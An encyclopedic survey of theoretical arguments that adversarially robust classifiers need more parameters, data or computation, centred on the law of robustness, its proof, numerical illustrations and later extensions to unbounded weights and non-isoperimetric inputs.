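# Theoretical arguments that adversarial robustness requires more parameters, more data or more computation

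## What adversarial robustness is, and the resources it may cost

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or the name of an animal to a photograph. Machine learning produces a classifier by adjusting a large collection of numbers, called parameters, until the program labels a set of training examples correctly. The resulting classifier can label nearly every new photograph correctly and still fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to one. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, give a well-known example in which a neural network labels a picture of a pig as an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for a person to see. An input altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and co-authors coined the term in 2013 for image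 networks. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that researchers on spam filtering had studied the problem well before that.

A classifier is adversarially robust if an opponent who alters its input within stated limits cannot make it err. Robust classifiers have proved much harder to build than accurate ones, and since 2018 theorists have tried to work out whether that difficulty is unavoidable and what resources would be needed to overcome it.

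### Standard error and robust error

Suppose that nature draws labelled inputs (x, y) from some distribution D. The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that f(x) ≠ y on a random draw. Robust error needs one more ingredient, a statement of what the attacker may do. The perturbation set U(x) contains every altered version of x that the attacker may submit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) this set serves as the formal description of the attacker's power. The robust error, in the form that Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use, is

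robust error of f = Pr over (x, y) from D [ f(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ].

If U(x) contains only x, this is the standard error, and enlarging U(x) can never lower it. Using the formula also amounts to assuming an attacker with unlimited skill, because a single misclassified point in U(x) counts as a failure, however long it would take to find.

For images, most theorems take U(x) to be a ball, meaning all points within distance ε of x. Under the maximum norm, each pixel may change by at most ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may be at most ε. For strings of bits, the usual distance is the number of flipped bits. U(x) can also be a different kind of set, such as all small rotations of an image. Robustness against one perturbation set does not guarantee robustness against a larger one.

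The formula compares f(z) with the label of the original input, but other definitions of a successful attack exist. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three, in which the prediction at z differs from the prediction at x, from the true label of x, or from the true label of z. All three agree when the classifier is right at x and the true label is constant across U(x), which is roughly the case for images that look identical to a person. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of a parity function, whose label depends on whether the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. Flipping one of those bits changes the true label, so by the formula above even a perfectly correct classifier has robust error 1. For this reason they prefer to compare f(z) with the true label of z. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019)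 notes that this error usually can't be measured, because the altered inputs have no labels.

### How many tiny changes add up

The simplest vulnerable classifier is a linear one. It multiplies each of d input coordinates by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and answers according to the sign of the score. An attacker who may shift each coordinate by ε, and who wants to lower the score, subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. Coordinate i then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, and the total change is

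ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), usually written ε‖w‖₁.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that an attacker's effect on the score grows with dimension. If the weights on d coordinates have average size m, shifting each coordinate by only ε can move the score by εmd. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. With 10,000 coordinates, weights of 1 and shifts of 0.01, random signs typically move the score by about 1, while the attacker moves it by 100. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much.

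High-dimensional tasks are not inherently fragile, as a task constructed by Nakkiran (2019) in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* shows. A coin flip sets the label y to +1 or −1, and each of n coordinates independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A single coordinate is weak evidence of y, but the sum of all n coordinates averages 0.02n in the direction of y, with a standard deviation of about √n. For n = 100,000 these values are 2,000 and about 316, so the sign of the sum almost always matches y. An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε = 1/2 can shift the sum by 50,000, enough to reverse its sign. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier fails under this attack on at least a fixed fraction of inputs, however large n becomes.

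Yet this weakness comes from restricting the classifier to be linear, and one nonlinear step removes it. If the classifier rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding, the rounding undoes every change smaller than 1, so the robust error falls to the tiny standard error.

It is less clear how much of this applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave almost linearly near a given input, and an attack derived from that approximation made one of their networks mislabel 89.4% of altered digits. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this premise failed a direct test, because the networks were markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The adding-up argument, which is a proof for linear classifiers, is therefore only a heuristic for deep networks, although it does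 produce working attacks.

### Smoothness, margin and a safe radius

A more general tool is the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. A function with a small constant is smooth. Suppose a two-class classifier predicts the sign of a score F with Lipschitz constant L, and |F(x)| = m at some input x. Flipping the prediction requires changing the score by at least m, which requires moving the input by at least m/L. So every point closer than m/L to x receives the same label as x.

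With more than two classes, the network produces one score per class, and the relevant quantity is the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting safe radius as

margin / (c · L), where c is √2 for the Euclidean norm and 2 for the maximum norm.

The constant appears because the attacker can shrink the margin by both lowering the leading score and raising its rival. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the margin and L alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Such a radius, within which a proof rules out any change of prediction, is called a certified radius. The same reasoning applies to the linear example. Under the maximum norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear score is ‖w‖₁, so the plain sum in Nakkiran's task has a typical safe radius of 0.02n/n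 = 0.02, far short of 1/2.

Brau and colleagues caution that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong prediction can also be certified. They add that the true Lipschitz constant of a trained network is generally unknown. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound with little computation, but this bound is usually so large that the certified radius is too small to be useful.

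A small Lipschitz constant together with a large margin is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Nakkiran's rounding classifier has a score that jumps when a coordinate crosses zero, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. It is still robust, because the data lie at +1 and −1, where the rounding function is flat. Proving that a classifier must have a large Lipschitz constant therefore does not by itself prove that its robust error must be large.

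### VC dimension

Many of the theorems also need a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. The standard one is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Classifiers on the number line that output 1 to the right of some threshold and 0 to the left have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label, but given two points they can never label the left one 1 and the right one 0. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can never label four points in all sixteen. In the worst case, the number of examples that ordinary learning needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension. The VC dimension is related to the number of parameters but is not the same. For networks built from piecewise linear units, *Nearly-tight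 VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) puts it at roughly the number of parameters times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of parameters. A family of sine waves has infinite VC dimension even though its only parameter is the frequency.

### Four resources

Claims that "robustness is expensive" often run together four different costs.

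A robust model may need more parameters, the numbers that define it, because it may need a more complicated boundary between classes. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the small boxes around those points, and separating the boxes then takes a more intricate boundary. Mądry and colleagues describe experiments consistent with this, in which small networks trained against a strong attack failed to learn a meaningful boundary and larger ones succeeded.

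Training examples and the computation used to learn from them are separate resources. Adversarial training, the most common practical defence, multiplies the computation per step but leaves the data set the same size. At each step it searches the perturbation set for an alteration that does the most damage, then adjusts the parameters to handle it. In principle, the two requirements can differ enormously. If the right classifier is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, the number of examples needed to single out a good one grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so on the order of a thousand may be enough, but no computer could try all the candidates.

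The remaining resource is computation per input, or inference-time computation, which is the number of operations a trained model performs to produce one answer. Randomized smoothing, a defence that Brau and colleagues review, labels many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It adds no parameters, but each answer requires running the model once per copy. In an ordinary network, parameters and computation per input tend to rise together, which is probably why people treat them as one, but they can vary independently. A huge lookup table has many parameters and answers almost instantly, whereas a small program that runs in a loop has few parameters and can compute for as long as its user allows. Nakkiran covers both resources with a single hypothesis about the "complexity" of robust classifiers, even though one of the constructions restricts the classifier's form and another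 restricts its running time.

### Possible explanations for vulnerability

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set out four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists for the task.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too many training examples.
3. A modest number of examples contains enough information, but extracting it takes an infeasible amount of computation.
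4. None of the above holds, and nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

People seem to classify images robustly, if not perfectly, which is evidence that robust classifiers exist. But Fawzi and co-authors had proved that when a smooth function turns Gaussian noise into images, every classifier has errors close to typical inputs. Bubeck and colleagues suspect that, for realistic images, the distance the theorem counts as close may be too large to matter. The case for a shortage of data rested on a task in d dimensions, found by Schmidt and co-authors, that takes one example to learn ordinarily and on the order of √d to learn robustly. However, Bubeck and colleagues showed that the logarithmic rule for candidates also holds for robust learning, so under fairly broad assumptions the data requirement stays moderate whenever a robust classifier exists. To support computational intractability,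 they constructed an artificial task where, for a large family of algorithms, robust learning is infeasible but ordinary learning is easy. There was also plenty of room in 2018 for undiscovered algorithms to do better. The best defence Bubeck and colleagues knew of scored below 50% on a standard set of small photographs under very small perturbations, while ordinary classifiers scored above 95% on unaltered ones.

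Within six months, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) added a possibility missing from their list. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* observes that a robust classifier might exist, and we might even have it, but it could still be useless because computing its answer on a single input takes too long. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, treat the resulting five possibilities as five "worlds". The expanded list covers data, computation for learning and computation per input, but has no separate entry for parameters.

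The answer can also depend on the task and, within a task, on ε. If ε is so large that the perturbation sets of typical inputs from opposite classes overlap, no robust classifier exists, even if one exists at smaller values of ε.

### What a lower bound establishes

Most results on the resources that robustness requires are lower bounds, which are proofs that no method of a specified kind can reach a goal with less than a stated amount of some resource. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a record of failed attempts, because another method might succeed where those failed. For example, Gilmer and co-authors trained networks to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger one, and found adversarial examples near most points. Bubeck and colleagues point out that a classifier that measures the distance from the centre solves the same task robustly.

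Lower bounds also differ in which tasks they cover. Most of the hardness results show only that robustness requires extra resources for some task, which takes a single example that may be designed for the proof. They refute the idea that robustness never requires extra resources, but leave open whether recognizing animals or filtering spam resembles the constructed example. Degwekar and colleagues study tasks where an efficient robust classifier exists but is infeasible to learn. Such tasks would yield working cryptography, and the researchers would find it very surprising if natural image tasks did that.

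Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that, for a class of given VC dimension, robust and ordinary learning need the same number of examples, up to a constant factor, to guarantee success on every distribution. This is consistent with the √d gap of Schmidt and co-authors because their distribution is unusually easy for ordinary learning. Robust learning can therefore need many more examples there without exceeding the number that ordinary learning needs in its worst case.

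Some tasks need no extra resources for robustness. For any moderate ε, telling all-black images from all-white ones robustly takes no more parameters, data or computation than doing so non-robustly. A lower bound that covers many tasks therefore has to include conditions that exclude such cases. The law of robustness, the best-known lower bound on parameters, excludes them by requiring noisy labels and inputs that are spread out in a particular way.

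## The law of robustness: why fitting noisy data smoothly takes more parameters

A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height, which are enough to fit two data points. As a rule of thumb, fitting n data points takes about n parameters, even for far more complicated functions and whatever the dimension of the inputs. Modern networks often have many more parameters than training examples, which theorists call overparameterization. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* recounts that the rule gave no reason for this. The law of robustness partly explains it. About n parameters are enough to fit n noisy points in d dimensions, but the fitted function then has to be steep somewhere. Fitting them smoothly takes about n times d parameters.

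### The 2020 conjecture

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, proposed the law for a simple architecture. A two-layer network with k neurons computes

a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x + b_k).

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the d input coordinates, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function ψ. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' results. The conjecture concerns n random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, each labeled +1 or −1 by a coin flip. Such data have no pattern, so a network can only memorize them.

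The conjecture is that, with high probability, every k-neuron network that fits these labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least a fixed multiple of √(n/k). About n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels, and at that size the conjectured minimum is of order √d. Making the minimum independent of n and d would take about n neurons, one per training example. Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, so these two networks have roughly n and nd parameters.

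The larger network is easy to build. With ψ(t) = max(t, 0), the neuron 10·ψ(xᵢ·x − 0.9) outputs 1 at the training point xᵢ and 0 outside a small cap around it. Random points in high dimensions lie far apart, so the caps do not overlap. Adding up n such neurons, each with the sign of its label, fits all the data with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. If the conjecture is right, no other design does much better than this one, which stores each training example in its own neuron.

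Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the bound when n is about as large as d, and weaker versions in other cases. They also ran an experiment with n = 10,000 and d between 10 and 5,000, training one network with n neurons and another with 10n/d. They estimated each network's Lipschitz constant by its steepest slope at 1,000 random points, which can underestimate the true value. The estimate stayed roughly constant for the larger network and grew in proportion to √d for the smaller one, as the conjecture predicts. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) settled the conjecture for networks with bounded weights, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses networks with unbounded weights.

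### The theorem

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the law to almost any model with adjustable numerical parameters, deep networks included. Suppose that the n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) are independent draws, with d-dimensional inputs of length about 1 and labels between −1 and 1. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance that remains in the label once the input is known. Under three assumptions, the following holds with high probability for all functions f that a model with p parameters can represent. If

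(1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ σ² − ε,

then, up to logarithmic factors, the Lipschitz constant of f is at least of order

(ε/σ) · √(nd/p).

For fixed ε and σ, this is √(nd/p), and setting p ≈ kd gives the conjectured √(n/k). The theorem measures fit by squared error. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers that also requires on the order of nd parameters.

Each label can be written as y = g(x) + z, where g(x) is the average label at x and z is noise that averages to zero. Even a model that had learned g perfectly would have a training error of about σ² because of the noise. A model can get a lower error only by memorizing some of the noise. For example, if the correct labels are +1 and −1 and annotators flip 5% of them at random, then σ² = 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19, and a training error of 0.09 means ε = 0.1. Without noise, the theorem would fail for easy tasks such as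 the all-black and all-white images.

**Isoperimetry.** This is the property that every smooth function of a random input is almost always close to its mean. Formally, a distribution satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

Pr[ |f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)).

The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere is the standard example. Let f(x) be the first coordinate of x, which has L = 1 and mean 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, and if c = 1, the chance of a value beyond ±0.1 is at most 2e⁻⁵⁰. Under isoperimetry, the same bound applies to deviations from the mean for every function with L = 1, however complicated. Suitably scaled Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on cubes also qualify.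 So do some positively curved surfaces, where d is the dimension of the surface, not of the surrounding space.

Real data often violate isoperimetry because they tend to form clusters. For example, a smooth function can be near 1 on all cats and near −1 on all dogs, so that it is almost never close to its mean. Bubeck and Sellke therefore allow a mixture of isoperimetric distributions, provided that there are far fewer clusters than examples. If every example had its own cluster, a smooth function could match each noisy label by taking the right value on each cluster. They add that a weaker form of concentration would still give a weaker law, n√d/p. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, but its bound is weaker by a factor of √d.

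The law assumes **bounded parameters**. No parameter may be larger than some polynomial in n and d, and a small change to the parameters may change the output only slightly. Without these limits, a single parameter could encode a whole function by giving its position in a list of all smooth functions, up to some precision. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, which ranges up to 2 to the power 2ᵈ. The network's Lipschitz constant never exceeds the order of d^(3/2), yet for any n up to 2ᵈ/100, some value of the parameter fits at least three quarters of n random labels. With p = 1, the law would require a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd), which is exponentially large in d when n is near 2ᵈ/100. Bubeck and Sellke do not know how to write the network's nonlinearity explicitly, but the network shows that some limit on the parameters is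 necessary.

### The proof

Amin Karbasi of Yale told Quanta Magazine that the proof is "very elementary". Earlier attempts tried to measure the size of the whole class of networks. Bubeck and Sellke began with a single function, fixed in advance, and asked how likely it is to fit random data by chance. The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, the fit is exact, and constants in exponents are left out.

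1. *One function.* Let f have Lipschitz constant L. Its mean is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1. Suppose that it is at least 1 away from +1. By isoperimetry, a random input then satisfies f(x) = 1 with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). About half of the n labels are +1, and the inputs are independent, so f fits all of those labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).

2. *Many functions.* Given N such functions, the probability that at least one of them fits is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²). This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L².

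3. *Infinitely many functions.* Real-valued parameters give infinitely many functions, so the sum in step 2 is useless as it stands. The remedy is a net, a finite grid of parameter settings so fine that every allowed function stays within ε/8 of some function on the grid. Suppose that the parameters lie in a region of diameter W, and that moving them by a distance r changes the output by at most Jr. A grid of (1 + 60WJ/ε)ᵖ points is then enough, so log N is at most p · log(1 + 60WJ/ε). That is p times a logarithm.

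4. *Solving for L.* A fit is plausible only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

The factor d comes from the first step. A function that outputs only +1 and −1, with no smoothness condition, matches n coin flips with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For a class of N such functions to be likely to contain a match, log N must be about n, which takes about n parameters, the old rule of thumb. A smooth function is much less likely to match the flips, because in high dimensions it is nearly constant on nearly all inputs and so rarely produces both labels. Its probability of matching is exp(−nd/L²), so the class needs d/L² times as many parameters.

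The third step shows why the size of the parameters matters little until it becomes extreme. If WJ/ε is 10¹², the logarithm is only about 32. In the one-parameter counterexample, W is 2 to the power 2ᵈ, so the logarithm is of order 2ᵈ. This is more than the number of training examples, which makes the bound useless. J can also grow exponentially with the number of layers, which is why the general bound for a network with D layers is √(nd/(Dp)).

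A model that fits noisy labels only partly must still correlate with the noise. Expanding the squared error shows that if a function f has training error below σ² − ε, the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ is at least ε/4. We can split f(xᵢ) into the mean of f and a deviation from it. The mean contributes almost nothing, because it is multiplied by the average of the noise, which is close to zero regardless of f. The deviations are of size L/√d, so averaging their products with n independent noise terms gives a value of order L/√(nd). The probability that this average reaches ε by chance is about exp(−ε²nd/L²), and the remaining steps are the same as before.

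### Why the bound is nearly tight

This lower bound is close to the best possible, because Bubeck and Sellke exhibit functions that nearly attain it. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are almost perpendicular to one another, so they are typically about 1.4 apart, and if n is at most polynomial in d, all pairs are at least 1 apart with high probability. One such function has a bump centered on each training point, with height equal to the label and sides that fall to zero at a distance of, for example, 1/2. The bumps do not overlap, so their sum fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of 2. Specifying the function takes d coordinates and one label per example, or n(d + 1) parameters in total.

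With fewer parameters, one can first project the inputs onto a fixed subspace of d′ = p/n dimensions. Storing the projected examples takes about nd′ = p numbers. The projection shrinks typical distances by a factor of √(d′/d), so the bumps must be narrower, and their sides steeper, by the same factor. The Lipschitz constant is then of order √(d/d′) = √(nd/p), which matches the lower bound. This works as long as d′ is at least of order log n, since with fewer dimensions some projected points would land too close together. Up to constants and logarithms, the construction covers all p from n to nd.

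The sum of bumps is smooth and fits the data perfectly, but it is useless as a classifier because it is zero on nearly every new input. Conversely, a function can be steep in places without much effect on typical inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data and still have an exponentially small average squared slope. The law bounds the slope at the steepest point, which a random input may never come near.

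### A numerical case

With one million training examples in 100 dimensions, nd is one hundred million. The law then gives the following values, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is the certified radius, 1 divided by the Lipschitz constant, at a training point for a model that fits labels of ±1 exactly.

| Parameters p | Parameters per example | Smallest Lipschitz constant, √(nd/p) | Largest radius it can certify |
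|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4,000,000 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 25,000,000 | 25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the Lipschitz constant takes four times as many parameters. More data makes matters worse if the model stays the same size and still fits the noise. With four million examples, every number in the third column would double.

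The table shows only how the bound scales, because the constants in the published proof are far from 1. In the version for finitely many functions, the exponent nd/L² is divided by 10,000. With that constant, a logarithmic factor of 30, an exact fit and c = 1, the proved minimum Lipschitz constant for one million parameters is about 0.02 instead of 10. But any function that equals +1 at one point of the unit sphere and −1 at another must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because the points are at most 2 apart. Taken literally, the theorem therefore rules out nothing for data of this size, and it becomes informative only when nd/p is very large. The true constants may well be much better, but applying the law to actual networks means assuming that they are.

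### Comparison with trained networks

Bubeck and Sellke made that assumption and several others when they compared the law with experiments, and they called the comparison highly speculative. Their main case is the capacity experiment in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The experimenters started with a tiny network, with two and four filters in its first layers and 64 hidden units after them, and repeatedly doubled its size. They trained each version against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.3. The smallest networks gave every image the same label, which is right about 10% of the time. Robust test accuracy jumped to roughly 90% at around 2×10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at around 3×10⁶.

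The law's prediction depends on the choice of d. Using the pixel count would give nd ≈ 5×10⁷, but images of digits occupy only a small part of image space. Bubeck and Sellke so assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which puts nd between 10⁶ and 10⁷. They judged this far more accurate than the old rule of one parameter per example, and it is for the network with 95% accuracy. At the jump to 90%, however, the old rule is too low by a factor of about three and the bottom of the predicted range is too high by a factor of about five, so the experiment does not clearly favour the law.

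Their own list of caveats is long:

- Nobody knows the right effective dimension. The scale of the data matters too, because for isoperimetry a sphere of radius r behaves as if it had d/r² dimensions.
- MNIST has no obvious noise level. They tentatively identified it with the few per cent of errors that good non-robust models make.
- The law concerns Euclidean distance, whereas the attacker in the experiment had a limit on each pixel.
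- The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiment measured robust error on new images. They called the relation between these quantities a "fantastic open problem", which More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up.

For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they counted 1.4×10⁷ images of about 2×10⁵ numbers each. Assuming an effective dimension roughly 100 times smaller than 2×10⁵, they estimated that a robust model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The networks then being trained for robustness on ImageNet had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggested that good robust models for ImageNet might not yet exist because networks were still too small.

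The conclusion is very sensitive to the inputs. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used distances between neighbouring images to estimate that ImageNet has an intrinsic dimension of only 26 to 43. With d = 40, the prediction drops to about 6×10⁸ parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. The number of images is also debatable, since the standard robustness benchmark uses a subset of ImageNet with about 1.28 million images. With that n and d = 40, the prediction is about 5×10⁷ parameters. The scale effect in the first caveat could raise the effective dimension again, but nobody has measured by how much. Defensible choices of n and d can therefore change the forecast by a factor of several hundred or more, which makes it a weak test of the theory.

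Larger networks have helped since then. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised the maximum size from about 200 million parameters to one billion and trained on more than a billion images. Their model classified 71.0% of ImageNet test images correctly under an attack that could change each pixel by 4/255, beating the earlier record by 11.4 percentage points. But they increased the data about a thousandfold and the parameters only fivefold. At roughly one parameter per image, the law implies that a model that fits label noise must be steep, so the improvement probably came from a model that was not memorizing noise. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, also trained on web-scale data and reached 60.0% under the same size of attack without training on ImageNet's labels. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail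 human-aligned categorization* (2026) still gave the sizes of its robust ImageNet classifiers in millions of parameters. All of these models have far fewer than 10¹⁰ parameters, so the forecast remains untested.

### Distillation and early stopping

The law also limits how smoothly a small network can fit noisy data when it is trained by distillation, a procedure in which it learns to imitate a large network that was trained first. The theorem covers every setting of the small network's parameters, so it applies however those parameters were found.

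The large network could still help decide which small network to build. If it has P parameters, and the small network keeps s of them and sets the rest to zero, there are at most Pˢ ways to choose which to keep. The choice therefore adds at most s · log P to log N in the proof. Even for P = 10¹², log P is about 28. If the logarithmic factor was already around 30, log N roughly doubles and the minimum Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of about 1.4. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the original network would have to be exponentially large for distillation to weaken the bound much.

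Early stopping is more promising, because the law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, σ². If training stops when the error reaches σ², the model does not have to memorize noise, and the theorem does not prevent it from being both small and smooth. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) as confirmation. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, robust test error fell to 43.2% and then rose to 51.4% by the end, even though the training loss kept falling. On ImageNet, robust test error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%.

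The pattern fits the law, but it also fits other explanations. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using robust test error, and did not estimate a noise level or measure Lipschitz constants. They also found that changing the size of the network did not eliminate the overfitting. If a shortage of parameters were the only cause, a large enough network should have been able to fit the noise smoothly. Either all of their networks were too small for that, or training did not find the smooth solutions that a larger network can represent.

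## Where the law of robustness holds and where it fails

The law of robustness assumes that a model's parameters are bounded, that its inputs satisfy isoperimetry, and that it outputs a number rather than a label. Later work has relaxed each of these assumptions, though sometimes the resulting law is weaker. The law is only a lower bound, so a model with enough parameters can still be fragile.

### Networks with unbounded weights

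The one-parameter network that Bubeck and Sellke built to show that parameters need some limit has three layers. With two layers and the most common kind of neuron, the law needs no such limit. Yitzchak Shmalo proved this in July 2026, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. The result covers ReLU neurons, which apply the function max(t, 0), and any other neuron whose function consists of finitely many connected straight pieces. Suppose that the inputs are random points on a sphere in three or more dimensions and the labels are coin flips. With high probability, every network with k neurons that fits the labels then has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

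√(n / (k · log(knd))),

however large its weights are. Apart from the logarithm, this is the bound that Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured in 2020.

The original proof uses a fine grid over all parameter settings, which would need infinitely many points if the weights were unbounded. Shmalo's proof instead uses a grid over the functions the network can compute. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a hyperplane and rises linearly on the other, so it has a kink along that hyperplane. Neurons with the same hyperplane can cancel; for example, 10⁶ · max(x₁, 0) and −10⁶ · max(x₁, 0) sum to zero. Merging all such neurons leaves the function unchanged and ensures that each remaining kink lies on a different hyperplane.

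Kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. Two different hyperplanes overlap at most in a set of lower dimension, and finitely many such sets cannot cover a whole hyperplane, so every kink contains a point that lies on no other kink. Near that point all the other neurons are linear, so crossing the hyperplane changes the network's slope by exactly α, the coefficient of the neuron that bends there. The slope is between −L and L on both sides, so |α| is at most 2L. For example, 1,000 · max(x₁, 0) − 1,000 · max(x₁ − 0.001, 0) never exceeds 1, but its slope is 1,000 in the thin strip between its two kinks. A smooth network can have enormous weights, but it can always be rewritten with moderate ones, and a finite grid is enough for those.

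The argument fails on a circle because a line crosses it at only two points, and other lines can pass through the same points, so kinks there can cancel. It also fails for neurons with a smooth activation function ψ, which have no kinks. The combination (ψ(t + η) − ψ(t))/η stays smooth as η shrinks, even though its coefficients, 1/η and −1/η, grow without limit. For general activation functions, Shmalo proved the conjecture only for networks with very few neurons.

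The proof depends on the number of kinks rather than the number of weights, so it also covers layers that reuse weights. A convolutional layer that applies the same F filters at S positions in an image counts as at most F · S ReLU neurons.

### Inputs without isoperimetry

The factor d in √(nd/p) comes from isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang considered arbitrary distributions on the unit ball. For these distributions, the probability that a function with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its mean by t is at most about exp(−t²/L²), with no d in the exponent. The rest of the proof still holds and gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of order ε√(n/p).

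Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit. They noted that robust networks for ImageNet, which has roughly 10⁷ images, have 10⁷ to 10⁸ parameters. However, a lower bound that allows a smooth fit is not evidence that one exists, and this bound rules out very little. Wu and colleagues also showed, as Peter (2026) recalls in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, that a model needs about nε² parameters, up to logarithmic factors, to get ε below the noise level at all. With that many parameters, ε√(n/p) is about 1, so the bound never rises far above 1 for any model that can fit the data.

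Their second bound holds for any number of parameters. Every function that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), because when n points share a d-dimensional ball, a typical point has a neighbour within a distance of about n^(−1/d), and noise often gives neighbours different labels. Ignoring constants, a million points force a slope of about a million in one dimension but only 1.15 in 100 dimensions, where a slope of 10 would take 10¹⁰⁰ examples. Wu and colleagues suggest that discarding data may help when n is huge compared with the dimension, but early stopping can also avoid the bound without losing any data.

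Many natural distributions are less concentrated than isoperimetry requires but still have exponential tails, so the chance of a deviation t falls like exp(−t√d/L). One example is a distribution with independent Laplace coordinates, each with a density that falls off as e^(−|x|). Bubeck and Sellke expected only the weaker law n√d/p for such data. Peter proved that the full √(nd/p) law holds as long as Q ≤ 61n. Here Q is roughly the logarithm of the number of grid points in the proof, which is p times a logarithmic factor.

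If the logarithmic factor is 30, this condition allows only about two parameters per example. At that size the law already implies a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d, so Peter's theorem gives the full bound only for functions that are already steep. For larger models, the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant drops to order n√d/Q. A smooth fit then requires only about n√d parameters, rather than nd, ignoring logarithmic factors.

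Some of this loss is unavoidable. For Q above 2²⁸n, Peter constructed Laplace-distributed data and a class of functions that attains the lower level, up to a constant. The construction encodes a huge list of functions in one extremely sensitive parameter. It therefore establishes how strong a law stated in terms of Q can be, but does not show that an ordinary network could attain the lower level. It is unknown whether the loss is avoidable for Q between 61n and 2²⁸n.

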